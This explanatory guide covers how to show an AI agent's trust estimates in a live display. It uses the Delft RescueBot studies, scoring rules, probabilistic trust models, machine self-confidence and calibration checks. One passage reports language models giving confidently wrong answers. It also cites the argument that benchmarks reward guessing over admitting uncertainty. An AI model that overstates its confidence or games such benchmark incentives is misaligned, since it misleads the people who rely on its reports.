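# How to show people an AI agent's internal trust estimates in a real-time display

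## What an agent's trust estimates are and why they are shown

Some AI agents that work beside people keep a running estimate of how far they can rely on a particular person for a particular task. Some also estimate how likely they are to do their own task well. These estimates are numbers in the software that affect whether the agent waits for help, acts on a report or redoes a job. A trust display shows the person these numbers, or a simpler version of them, during the work. Researchers in robotics and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) use words such as trust and belief for these stored values, without claiming that the machine has feelings.

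### The rescue game

The closest experiment on such displays comes from Delft University of Technology. In *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025), 120 people each played a simulated rescue mission with a robot called RescueBot. Each pair had ten minutes to find six victims on a flat grid map of ten areas and carry them to a safe zone.

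Two bachelor's theses from the same project give the rules in more detail. According to Dumitrescu (2024), whose thesis is on explaining the robot's trust through live charts, three of the victims have critical injuries, and the player cannot rescue them without the robot. The other three have mild injuries, so one partner can rescue them alone, though two are faster. Eight obstacles block the way into rooms. Removing rocks takes both partners, only the robot can remove trees, and either partner can clear stones. Uleia (2024), in *Communicating trust-based beliefs and decisions in human-AI teams*, adds that the player can see only within two cells of their own position. Half the map is under water, which slows everyone down, and two of the victims are elderly and take longer to rescue. The player uses fixed buttons in a chat panel to announce a search, ask for help with an obstacle, report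 a victim or answer the robot's requests.

Because each partner sees so little of the map, they depend on each other's reports, and the robot has to work out which ones to act on. It keeps separate estimates for searching rooms, removing obstacles and rescuing victims. When the player announces a search, the estimate for searching rises. If the player claims to have searched an area but the robot finds a stone blocking the way in, that estimate falls, and the robot checks the other areas the player claims to have searched. A false report of a critically injured victim lowers the robot's trust more than a false report of a mildly injured one. Once the estimate is low, the robot stops asking for help and carries mildly injured victims and clears stones by itself. Uleia's reason for this rule is that waiting for an unreliable partner wastes time.

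The two theses differ on how the robot treats the player in the first minutes of play, when it has seen little. In Dumitrescu's account, the robot trusts the player by default until its estimates have settled, but under Uleia's conditions it cannot trust the player while its confidence in its estimates is still zero. A player who sees the robot working alone in the second minute would therefore draw different conclusions under the two rules.

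### Three quantities that share the name of trust

RescueBot's number for the player is a measure of *artificial trust*, an AI agent's estimate of how far it can rely on a particular person for a particular task. In *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) trace the term to a 2021 paper, where it was meant to distinguish such estimates from a human's trust in another person or a machine. They also report that the idea is controversial, because some researchers hold that only humans can trust and some people worry about a machine classing them as untrustworthy.

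In the Delft work, artificial trust has two main components. The *competence belief* is the agent's estimate of whether the person can do the task, and the *willingness belief* is its estimate of whether the person will do it. Both are specific to a task. A patient who relies on a doctor for a diagnosis has no special reason to rely on the same doctor for a restaurant tip. *Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2023), an earlier outline, also includes how much the agent needs the person for the task. RescueBot also tracks *belief confidence*, or how settled its estimate of the player is. This confidence rises when successive observations agree. The robot uses all this to make a *trust decision*, a yes or no on relying on the player for the task at hand.

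Showing artificial trust on the screen lets a player respond to it. If the bar for searching drops, the player can expect the robot to search rooms again and plan around that, or start announcing searches. The player may also see that the robot has drawn the wrong conclusion. For example, Uleia lists pressing a button twice among the events that lower the competence belief, but only the player knows if the second press was an accident. Spotting such errors matters because nobody has an independent measure of how trustworthy a person is in such a setting. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman name the lack of one as their main obstacle.

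*Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) defines *machine self-confidence* as an agent's perceived ability to achieve its assigned goals after accounting for uncertainty about the world, its own state, and its own reasoning and execution. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) works through the example of a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. Roadside sensors give only a rough idea of where the gang is. A human supervisor, who neither steers the truck nor knows its software, can approve or abort the run before it starts.

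One low number is reason enough to keep the truck in the depot. Israelsen and colleagues split self-confidence into five parts: whether the agent has understood what the user wants, whether its model fits the world, whether its planning method is good enough, whether the likely outcomes are acceptable, and how earlier runs went. These parts matter more to an engineer than to the supervisor. A poor planning score may mean the agent needs more computing time, while a poor outcome score may only mean the deadline is too tight.

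The word "confidence" can be misleading here. The confidence bar in a Delft display shows belief confidence, which is how firm the robot's estimate of the player is. It doesn't show how likely the robot is to clear a tree. A screen that shows both quantities needs a different label for each.

Some agents also estimate how much the person trusts *them*. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026), Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues had a robot arm pour coarse salt, presented as a hazardous chemical, into a beaker that the participant was holding. Fourteen people each completed sixteen rounds, repeatedly choosing which of two arm movements did more to promote their trust. Software then predicted these choices from measures of the person's and the robot's movement with 84 percent accuracy. The person's reaction time and attention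 to the task contributed most to the predictions.

That figure should be treated with some caution. It rests on 210 real comparisons, which the researchers supplemented with 630 synthetic ones, and a preference between two movements carries less information than a level of trust. The same behaviour also meant different things in different people: closer attention to the task went with more trust in one participant and less in another. If such an arm slowed down because it mistook hesitation for distrust, a display would let the person see and correct the mistake.

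Okamura and Yamada (2020) used this kind of estimate in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*. In their experiment, 116 people inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone whose automatic inspection could become less reliable depending on the weather. The system watched when users relied on the drone, inferred from this when their trust no longer matched its performance, and showed a cue so that they could reconsider leaving the inspection to it. Reliance is an imperfect guide to trust, as Tielman and colleagues point out, and people can't fill in questionnaires continuously. Researchers can still compare estimates of human trust with occasional self-reports, as *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) does with its real-time estimates, but they have no equivalent check for artificial trust.

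### Why more trust is not the aim

*Natural trust* is a person's trust in the AI agent. Tielman and colleagues use a standard definition from 2004, on which trust is the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Most writers distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is what the person does. For example, a player with forty seconds left may leave the last victim to a robot they barely trust.

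A person overtrusts an agent when they expect it to perform better than it will, and undertrusts it when they expect worse. The truck's supervisor could trust it too much and send it out on a night when the gang is near the route, or trust it too little and leave the doughnuts to go stale in the depot on a night when the road is clear. A good display would lower trust in the first case and raise it in the second, so the average trust score across many nights might hardly change even if the supervisor's decisions were much better.

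The aim is therefore *appropriate reliance*, which means following the agent when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, sorts the possible outcomes as follows.

| The agent is | The person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| right | accepts its suggestion | proper use |
| right | overrides it and makes things worse | disuse |
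| wrong | accepts its suggestion | misuse |
| wrong | overrides it with a better choice | proper disuse |
| wrong | overrides it with another mistake | error |

Appropriate reliance consists of proper use and proper disuse. The bottom row is easy to forget, but a display can lead someone to recognize that the agent is wrong and still leave them with no better idea of what to do.

Chen and colleagues state that they do not expect trust to rise when an agent reveals more about itself. If the extra information shows that the agent is unreliable, trust should fall. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) similarly argues for "satisficing", or seeking enough trust for the job, whereas earlier work concentrated on repairing trust after a failure. Most research has nonetheless tried to raise trust, and Tielman and colleagues say that deliberately lowering misplaced trust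 is under-studied. In the Delft study, people reported more trust in the robot when it gave reasons for its estimates, but the result does not show whether the robot deserved the extra trust.

An agent can also trust a person too much or too little. Tielman and colleagues suggest that in morally sensitive situations, it may be safer for the agent to trust the human slightly too much and for the human to trust the agent slightly too little.

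The literature uses *calibration* in two senses. Applied to an agent's numbers, it means the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. If the truck estimates an 80 percent chance of success on each of a hundred runs, about eighty should succeed. "Trust calibration" usually means the fit between a person's trust and what the system can do. A supervisor who has learned to ignore a truck's inflated numbers has trust that fits the truck's abilities, even though its estimates are badly calibrated. Reliance is different from both, and *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that people can rely heavily on a system even when their trust in it fits badly.

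### What the person needs to see

Centeio Jorge and colleagues argue that an agent which acts on its estimates of a person should communicate them, because otherwise the person sees what the agent does but not why. They distinguish *transparency*, which means showing what the agent estimates, from *explanation*, which means giving the reason an estimate has its value or why it changed. For example, a shrinking bar for searching provides transparency, while a message that the estimate fell because the player reported a victim without first announcing a search provides an explanation.

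Chen and colleagues use "transparency" more broadly, for everything in an interface that helps an operator understand an agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, has become a common way to sort that material. It borrows from the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands what it means and projects what will happen next. The model has three levels:

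- **Level 1** covers what the agent is doing: its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- **Level 2** covers why: its reasoning, and the constraints it takes into account.
- **Level 3** covers what it expects: predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions.

A hypothetical screen for RescueBot could show at level 1 that the robot is about to clear the stones at area 4 by itself. Level 2 would add that the player agreed to help with the last obstacle but never came. Level 3 would give a 70 percent chance of reaching the victim behind the stones before time runs out. Artificial trust appears on such a screen mostly at level 2, as a reason for the robot's actions, while machine self-confidence belongs at level 3. The Delft displays mainly show the robot's current estimates and the reasons for them. Their closest feature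 to level 3 is the belief confidence bar, which measures uncertainty about the player but does not forecast anything about the mission.

An operator does not always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues give the example of a decision under time pressure, where the proposed action and its expected result may be enough without the reasoning. They also expect *workload*, the mental effort a task demands, to rise with the amount of information on the screen, although an agent that works out the chances of success spares the operator some calculation. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* cites the burden of constantly watching such cues as one reason researchers have turned to systems that choose when to show them.

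The steps in designing a display have a natural order, because an early mistake spoils the later steps. The designer first computes the estimates and checks them against what actually happens, since drawing a wrong number clearly makes the error more persuasive. The designer then reduces the estimates to what the person can use. Uleia's first design had six bars, one for competence and one for willingness on each of three tasks, and she merged them into three because she feared overloading the player. After that, the designer draws the marks, times the updates, decides whether to explain the changes, and tests the display with people doing the task.

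## Computing the estimates and checking them against outcomes

Researchers have been giving software a stored level of trust for at least thirty years. *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994) presented a formalism that programmers could build into an artificial agent so it could make decisions based on trust. The Delft model builds on that idea and is small enough to work through on paper.

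### The Delft scoring rules

RescueBot keeps a competence belief and a willingness belief about the player for each of three tasks: searching rooms, removing obstacles and rescuing victims. All six beliefs start at 0, which is neutral, and stay between -1 and 1. Uleia considered separate beliefs for each kind of obstacle but rejected them because the map has only two rocks, and two observations are too few for a score to stabilize.

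Each relevant action by the player moves one or both beliefs by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. The step is larger for actions that matter more or need both partners. In Uleia's version, the steps for obstacles are 0.1 for stones, 0.2 for a tree and 0.4 for a big rock. The steps for victims are 0.2 for a mild injury and 0.4 for a critical one.

Take a player who truthfully reports a mildly injured victim, agrees to help carry a critically injured one, and then never comes. Leaving out an adjustment for the player's likely preferences, the rescue beliefs change like this:

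| Event | Competence | Willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Reports a mildly injured victim truthfully | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agrees to a joint rescue of a critical victim | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Fails to turn up | -0.2 | 0.2 |

The broken promise lowers both beliefs by 0.4, because the robot cannot tell whether the player got stuck in the flooded half of the map or went elsewhere. Most events in Uleia's scheme move the two beliefs together. Answering or ignoring a message changes only willingness, and slips such as announcing the same room twice lower only competence. The gap between the two numbers therefore depends largely on how often the player replied to the robot, so it measures less than the words "competence" and "willingness" suggest.

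The step sizes are judgements. Uleia chose hers by manual testing and recommends tuning them, and her fellow students on the project list different ones. Loghin (2024), who tested written summaries in a thesis with the same main title as Uleia's, raises both beliefs by 0.1 when the player announces a victim, by another 0.1 when the robot confirms the find, and by 0.2 when the player agrees to the critical rescue. The penalty for not coming is the same, so the player ends at 0 on both. Marossi (2024), in *Communicating Trust-based Beliefs and Decisions in Human-AI Teams using Visual Summaries*, uses even smaller rewards. The player ends at -0.3 for competence and -0.1 for willingness, plus 0.1 on one of the beliefs if the robot finds the first victim where the player said.

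Three descriptions of the same robot produce three different estimates of the same player, and the estimates differ even on whether willingness is positive or negative. Nothing in the game shows which estimate is right.

The limits at 1 and -1 can make a score depend on the order of events. If a belief is at 0.9, a gain of 0.4 raises it only to 1, and a loss of 0.4 then lowers it to 0.6. The same two events in the opposite order leave it at 0.9. Two players with the same gains and losses can therefore see different scores, and a player who asks why will need to see the events in order.

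### Allowing for what the player would rather do

The adjustment that the example left out applies only to willingness. Its logic is that helping with an unpleasant job is better evidence of willingness than helping with an easy one, and that refusing an easy job is worse than refusing a hard one. The robot scores each task for how attractive it should be, on three counts:

- The flood score is 1 if the task ends on dry ground, 0.5 if it keeps the player in the water, and 0 if it takes them into it.
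- The distance score is 1 minus the distance between the partners as a fraction of the map's diagonal.
- The victim score is 0 for the two elderly victims and 1 for the others.

Loghin and Marossi both give the distance score twice the weight of either the flood score or the victim score. For a rescue, the preference score is the flood score plus twice the distance score plus the victim score, all divided by four. The robot leaves out any score that does not apply to the task.

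Suppose the robot asks for help with the critically injured elderly woman. The player is half a diagonal away and would have to go into the water. The preference score is (0 + 2 × 0.5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.25. In Loghin's formula, agreeing adds an extra (1 - 0.25) ÷ 5 = 0.15 to willingness, while ignoring the request takes off an extra 0.25 ÷ 5 = 0.05. For an ordinary victim on dry ground right beside the player, the preference score is 1, so agreeing adds nothing extra and ignoring the request takes off an extra 0.2.

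This correction makes sense if players do dislike water and long walks. The students assumed they do, based on research on how people avoid effort, and did not ask them. In *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge (2026) suggests that a machine could ask teammates about their competence and willingness, which would give it better information. In one of her studies, people wanted artificial teammates to consider their willingness only when the work was not critical. In urgent work they cared most about efficiency. Searching for injured people is urgent, so adjusting for willingness may suit a warehouse better than this game.

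### How the robot decides whether to rely on the player

When a player claims to have searched a room, the robot marks the room as done if it trusts the player and otherwise treats the room as unsearched. According to Marossi, the robot makes this decision for every such claim.

Two tests concern the beliefs. Competence must be at least 0, and willingness must be at least (1 - preference score) ÷ 2. The willingness threshold is therefore 0 for a task the player should like and 0.5 for one they should hate. The example player's willingness of 0.2 is high enough for any task with a preference score of at least 0.6, but their competence of -0.2 is too low for any task.

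A single combined score would hide that failure, because a strong belief can make up for a weak one in the sum but not in the trust decision. Centeio Jorge and colleagues define artificial trust as competence plus willingness, and Uleia halves the sum to draw one bar per task. With either formula, this player scores exactly 0 for rescuing, the neutral point, even though one of the two beliefs is low enough to rule the player out.

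A third test involves belief confidence. The robot looks back over its most recent beliefs for a task. Confidence goes up if they have kept rising or kept falling, and goes down if they have gone back and forth. Loghin and Marossi give the steps as 0.2 for competence and 0.15 for willingness, so confidence can rise from zero to its maximum in three updates when both beliefs keep moving in one direction.

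When a decision comes up, the robot draws a random number between 0 and 1 and compares it with its confidence level. The accounts agree that if the number is lower, the robot goes on to check its beliefs, but they differ on what happens if it is higher.

Under Uleia's conditions, low confidence blocks trust, whereas Dumitrescu has the robot trust the player by default. Loghin and Marossi describe the same default, as does Sahin (2024) in *Communicating Trust Beliefs and Decisions in Human-AI Teams*. The 2025 paper mentions checking that confidence is above a threshold but does not specify what happens if it is not.

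The chance that the robot trusts the player under each rule is as follows:

| Belief confidence | Good beliefs, trust by default | Good beliefs, Uleia's rule | Poor beliefs, trust by default | Poor beliefs, Uleia's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If confidence is 0.3 when the player fails to turn up, the robot will keep trusting them seven times out of ten under one rule and never under the other. A confidence bar would look the same under both rules, but the player would need opposite advice on how to read it.

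Four of the five theses describe trust by default, and four of the students built the core of the model together. Every condition probably used the same rule, and Uleia's description is probably a slip, although each student also wrote code for their own condition. The page for the study's published data, *Dataset of User Study "Artificial Trust Communication..."* (2025), links to the full code that generated the data. Anyone who reuses the model should take the rule from that code and explain it to users in the same terms.

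Under either rule, the robot draws a random number each time, so it can rely on a player at one moment and refuse a moment later even though no estimate has changed. Someone watching the bars would see the behaviour change with no visible cause. A fixed cut-off would be easier to explain.

Marossi and Sahin also let confidence fall to -1, while the others stop it at 0. A negative value has the same immediate effect as 0, because the random number is never below either, but the robot then needs a larger number of consistent observations before it consults its beliefs again.

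### Models that produce a probability

A willingness belief of 0.2 is higher than 0.1 and lower than 0.3, but it does not correspond to any particular chance that the player will come when called. Probabilistic models give the robot an estimate that can be read as a probability.

The simplest method is to count how often a player turns up. Suppose a player has turned up for three out of four agreed rescues. The robot can add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that it doesn't jump to extremes on little evidence, and estimate the chance that the player turns up next time as 4 out of 6, or 67 percent. After 30 arrivals out of 40, the same calculation gives 31 out of 42, or 74 percent. The second estimate is much more certain, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far off it may be) of about 7 percentage points, compared with 18 for the first.

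Belief confidence in the Delft model instead tracks whether recent evidence points one way. If a player comes to the robot's rescue three times in four, the misses keep interrupting the run of rising beliefs, so confidence goes up and down without settling, even after forty rescues. If a player fails to come a few times in a row, belief confidence soon reaches its maximum. A designer who labels this measure "certainty" will mislead people about how much evidence there is.

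Counting has a weakness too, since it gives the robot no information about a task that the player has not yet tried. *A unified bi-directional model for natural and artificial trust in human–robot collaboration* (Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by describing a task by the capabilities it demands and a person by the capabilities they appear to have. Trust is the probability that the person will succeed, which is high when their capabilities exceed the demands. The agent doesn't know the person's true capabilities, so it averages this probability over the values it considers possible. The model is bi-directional because the same calculation can represent a person's trust in a robot.

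A simplified version with one capability shows how this works. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a player's skill at clearing obstacles being 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and an obstacle requires 0.6. An S-shaped curve converts the difference between skill and requirement into a chance of success, here about 12, 50 and 88 percent, for an average of 50 percent. For an easier obstacle that requires only 0.4, the chances are about 50, 88 and 98 percent, for an average of 79 percent.

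Now the player clears the harder obstacle, which makes low skill less plausible. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities with new evidence, shifts the weights on the three skill levels to about 8, 33 and 59 percent. The estimated chance of success on another obstacle of the same difficulty rises from 50 to 69 percent. The estimate for the easier obstacle also rises, even though the robot hasn't watched the player attempt it. In the Delft model, by contrast, a success with a big rock adds a fixed 0.4 to the beliefs for all obstacles.

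Centeio Jorge and colleagues cite simulations in which robots used trust of this kind to divide tasks efficiently between people and machines. But a capability model leaves out willingness, so it needs an addition to cover players who can help but prefer to look for victims alone.

Other models treat a person's state of mind as hidden and infer it from what the person does. *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) applies this to a person's trust in a robot that is clearing a table. The person can step in when the robot reaches for something fragile, and the robot revises its estimate of their trust based on whether they do. It can then move the sturdy bottles first and leave the wine glass until the person trusts it more.

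The same arithmetic works for artificial trust. Suppose a cooperative player comes 90 percent of the time when asked, an uncooperative one comes 30 percent of the time, and the robot starts out 70 percent sure that this player is cooperative. The robot should then expect the player to come with a probability of 72 percent. If the player doesn't come, the probability that they are cooperative drops to 25 percent, and the forecast for the next request drops to 45 percent. A fuller model also allows for people changing over time. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the player switches type between requests, the next forecast is 48 percent instead of 45.

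The 90 and 30 percent in that example are invented, as are the step sizes in the Delft tables. A designer would have to estimate them from recorded games, and a ten-minute mission includes only a few requests per player. But the probabilistic model produces forecasts that can be checked against what players do. If players with a forecast of 45 percent come 80 percent of the time, the designer can see that the forecast is too low.

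### Estimating the agent's own chances

Machine self-confidence raises a similar choice between scores and probabilities. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, the scheme used for the doughnut truck, has five parts, and the one for likely outcomes best shows how such a number is computed. The software simulates the delivery many times under its current plan and records the payoff of each run. The user sets a minimum acceptable payoff, and the software compares how far, on average, the good runs exceed that minimum with how far the bad runs fall below it.

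For example, suppose the line is 0, and seven runs in ten end at +4 and three at -6. Averaged over all ten runs, the gains come to 2.8 and the losses to 1.8. Dividing the difference by the total puts the comparison on a scale from -1 to 1, and here gives (2.8 - 1.8) ÷ 4.6, or about 0.22. If failed runs end at -20 instead of -6, because the gang takes the truck as well as the doughnuts, the losses average 6 and the score falls to about -0.36, even though the chance of success is still 70 percent.

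The score therefore summarizes whether the gamble is worth taking, which a supervisor may well want to know. But it isn't a probability, so showing 0.22 as "22 percent confident" would be wrong. The designer can check the 70 percent against real deliveries, but the score depends on both the simulation's accuracy and a judgement about costs that is the user's to make.

The part for planning quality compares the payoffs the truck's planner achieves with those expected from a trusted reference planner. A planner can score well and still face poor odds if the night is so dangerous that no plan would do much better. The other three parts are harder to reduce to a formula. For instance, a truck with a wrong map will run its simulations on that same map, so the simulations may not reveal the error.

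Many agents have no planner to simulate with and get their confidence from a neural network. A network that sorts camera images into "critical injury", "mild injury" and "no victim" produces a raw score for each class, and a standard formula converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. These *class probabilities* often aren't ready to display. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that modern image classifiers tended to give probabilities well above their actual accuracy.

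The same paper popularized a simple fix called temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities. With two classes and raw scores of 3 and 1, the network gives the first class 88 percent. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 73 percent. The designer picks the constant that best fits a set of labelled images the network was not trained on. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the network makes the same mistakes with lower confidence.

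Language models assign probabilities to words, which makes it harder to estimate whether an answer is correct. A model may spread its probability over several phrasings of the same fact, or give almost all of it to a single wording of a common misconception. Developers therefore often ask the model to state a percentage along with its answer. That percentage is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that it matches how often the answers are right.

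On hard questions, models' stated confidence has matched their accuracy very poorly. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), models answered expert-level questions and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. The models originally tested got most of the questions wrong while often claiming high confidence, and their calibration errors exceeded 70 percent. Newer models have since replaced them, and the exam's questions were selected because models of the time failed them, which is about the worst setting for a model's confidence. The result is a warning about difficult and unfamiliar tasks and doesn't measure the error rate of an ordinary assistant in 2026.

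Part of the cause may be how developers test their models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore one that admits uncertainty. The paper proposes penalizing wrong answers so that a model benefits from answering only when its confidence is above a stated level. If the level is 75 percent, a right answer should gain one point and a wrong answer should lose three, so a model that is exactly 75 percent sure gains nothing on average by answering.

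A *probe* is a small classifier that estimates whether a model's answer is right from its activations, the internal numbers it computes while working on a question, rather than from its words. To train one, a developer records the activations for several thousand questions and marks each answer right or wrong. The ​probe learns to predict the mark from the activations, and can then estimate the probability that the answer to a new question will be right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained probes on models that reason at length before answering, and found that the probes judged intermediate answers accurately and gave well-calibrated scores. When they used a probe to stop the reasoning once an answer seemed right, the models generated about a quarter less text with no loss of accuracy.

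To use a probe, a developer needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell a model only as an online service generally don't provide. The developer also needs training answers that have been reliably marked as correct or incorrect. A probe that works on mathematics problems may rely on signs of correctness specific to mathematics, so a team that wants one for a rescue robot has to train and test it on rescue decisions.

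### Checking the numbers

A designer can test the percentages from all these methods in the same way, by collecting many cases, grouping those with similar stated confidence, and comparing the stated figure with the share that turned out right. *Expected calibration error* summarizes the result in one number. It is the average size of the gap between each group's average stated confidence and its accuracy, whether the confidence was too high or too low, with larger groups given more weight.

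Suppose a display showed 90 percent next to 100 answers and 70 of them were right. The answers all share one estimate, so they form a single group. The gap between the estimate and the accuracy is 20 percentage points, which makes the expected calibration error 0.20. A perfectly calibrated agent would score 0.

Grouping answers by confidence matters because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall average. Suppose the same agent also gives 100 answers at 60 percent, of which 80 are right. Its average confidence and its accuracy over all 200 answers are now both 75 percent, so it looks perfectly calibrated. The error within each group is still 20 points, so the expected calibration error stays at 0.20. Someone who relied on the agent more at 90 percent than at 60 percent would be relying more on the answers that are less often right.

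An agent can have a low calibration error and still give users no help in deciding which answers to doubt. For example, an agent that is right 70 percent of the time could show "70 percent" beside every answer and have a calibration error of 0. The *Brier score* can reveal this problem, so a designer should look at both measures. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and lower is better. The agent that always states 70 percent scores 0.21. Another agent with the same accuracy might state 90 percent for sixty answers, of which 54 are right, and 40 percent for the other forty, of which 16 are right. Its calibration error is also 0, but its Brier score is 0.15 because it separates the safer answers from the riskier ones.

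The number of cases also matters. An agent whose 90 percent estimates are accurate will still get 7 or fewer right out of 10 about one time in fourteen, so ten cases prove little. With 100 cases, the same agent would almost never get 70 or fewer right. The test cases also need to resemble the real work, and the designer has to repeat the check after any change to the model, the instructions or the task.

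An estimate that fails the check against outcomes should stay off the screen until the designer has repaired it. Suppose a player has time for one trip and will leave the last critical victim's rescue route to the robot if it has at least an 80 percent chance of clearing a tree in time. If the display shows 90 percent when the true figure is 70, the player will make the wrong choice every time because they read the display correctly and acted on it. Without the number, they might have hesitated or watched how the robot performed. If the error is the same across situations, the designer can simply show 70 wherever the agent calculates 90, but if it varies, the designer needs a better estimate.

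Averages can hide that kind of variation, which is especially unfair when the estimate is about a person. Uleia reports that the game lagged on Windows laptops and ran more smoothly on Macs. The robot gives players a limited time to reach it, so a player whose slow laptop made them late would lose up to 0.4 on both beliefs. A forecast could be accurate on average and still be too low for everyone with a slow machine, so the check has to cover such groups separately.

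### What a trust score would have to predict

The Delft scores can't be checked for calibration as they stand. Checking a willingness belief of 0.2 would require knowing how often some outcome should occur at that score, and the model doesn't define this. Willingness itself can't serve as the outcome because no one can observe it.

Behaviour, however, can be recorded. A designer can choose an event that the robot will see, such as the player arriving within the time limit after agreeing to a joint rescue, and log the robot's beliefs at each request and the result. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, can then use data from some of the players to convert beliefs into probabilities, which the designer tests on the other players. If players with an estimated willingness of about 0.2 arrived in time 55 percent of the time in the first group and about as often in the second, the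 display can show 55 percent and label it "chance that you will come when you agree to help". This is narrower than "trust", and people can compare it with their own experience.

The published Delft data would be only a modest start. The full file has 140 rows of measures calculated from the game logs, which the researchers cut to 20 per condition for the 2025 paper. Centeio Jorge and colleagues also report that the robot's trust was consistently high, probably because the game encouraged people to behave reliably. Data with few unreliable players can't show whether low scores are accurate, and low scores are the most likely to cause offence or a bad decision.

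The robot's trust decisions also limit the evidence it collects. Once it stops trusting a player to help with obstacles, it clears stones by itself instead of asking for help. It then can't learn whether the player would have come, so a score that is too low can stay too low. Trusting by default when confidence is low reduces this problem early in the mission, because the robot keeps making requests and seeing the results. Later, the designer could have the robot send an occasional request to a player it distrusts, choosing jobs such as clearing a pile of small stones, where a no-show wastes only a few seconds.

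## Turning the estimates into marks a person can read

RescueBot keeps six beliefs about the player, a level of belief confidence for each of the three tasks, and a willingness threshold that changes with every request. Nobody can follow all of that while looking for six victims in ten minutes, so the designer first has to choose which numbers to leave off the screen, and then how to draw the rest. Leaving out the wrong number is harder to notice later than drawing one badly, because players never see the missing number and so can't complain about it.

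### What three bars leave out

Uleia's chart has one bar for searching, one for obstacles and one for victims, on a scale from -1 to 1. Each bar shows the average of the competence and willingness beliefs for that task. A bar is green above 0.05, red below -0.05 and orange in between, and the label on top of it uses the same cut-offs. A line at 0 separates favourable from unfavourable values. Uleia chose orange to signal that the robot's view could soon change.

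The orange band is so narrow that bars tend to skip it. Announcing a search raises both beliefs by at least 0.2, which takes the searching bar from 0 straight into green before the player has searched anything.

Averaging causes a more serious problem. Suppose the robot's beliefs about a player's rescue work are 0.6 for competence and 0.1 for willingness. The bar shows their average, (0.6 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.35, and is green. The robot then finds a mildly injured victim whose rescue has a preference score of 0.5, so the willingness threshold is (1 - 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.25, which is above the player's 0.1. If the robot goes by its beliefs, it carries the victim alone, as it would if the bar were red, while the player sees a green bar.

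This can happen over most of the green range. Competence can't exceed 1, so a bar at 0.35 guarantees only that willingness is at least -0.3. The bar would have to reach (1 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.625 to guarantee a willingness of 0.25, and 0.75 to guarantee the willingness of 0.5 that the least attractive jobs require.

Red bars are more dependable. A player passes the robot's tests only if both beliefs are at 0 or above, so a red bar, which shows a negative average, always means that at least one belief is too low. The robot may still rely on that player while its belief confidence is low. Apart from that exception, when the colours mislead, they make players look more trusted than they are.

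A designer could draw the lower of the two beliefs instead of the average. The example player's bar would drop to 0.1, which is closer to the truth but still green, because the colour changes at 0.05, not at the willingness threshold of 0.25. A better method is to subtract each belief's threshold from the belief and draw the smaller result. Competence is 0.6 above its threshold of 0 and willingness is 0.15 below its threshold, so the bar shows -0.15 and turns red.

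The drawback is that this bar changes when the player moves, because the preference score depends on the distance between the player and the robot. If the player walks to the robot's side from half a map diagonal away, the preference score for a rescue rises, and the threshold falls by half that amount. The bar then rises even though the robot's beliefs about the player haven't changed.

Showing the trust decision itself avoids this difficulty. A line such as "Victims: working alone" or "Victims: asking for your help" gives the player what they need for planning. It doesn't show how close the decision is to changing, or whether competence or willingness is limiting trust. This approach also requires replacing the robot's random draw with a fixed cut-off.

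Marking the threshold on the bar is the most informative fix and takes the most room. The threshold of 0.25 applies only to willingness, so a mark at that height on an averaged bar would be meaningless. The screen therefore needs separate bars for competence and willingness, but only for the current task, so it shows two bars instead of six. Between requests, a shaded band from 0 to 0.5 can replace the mark on the willingness bar. A player below the band fails for every job, one above it passes for every job, and one inside it passes or fails depending on the job.

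For a short mission, the best compromise is probably to show the decision in words with those two bars underneath. This is a judgement, since Uleia tested only the averaged bars.

### One value per task or one line over time

Dumitrescu's display has two plots beside the chat. The left plot is a line showing the robot's overall trust in the player over time, averaged over all three tasks and both beliefs. When the player hovers over a point, a short text gives the reason for the change, with an arrow for a rise or fall. An exclamation mark marks notable events in the robot's own behaviour. The right plot has three bars, for competence, willingness and belief confidence, each averaged over the tasks and shown as a percentage.

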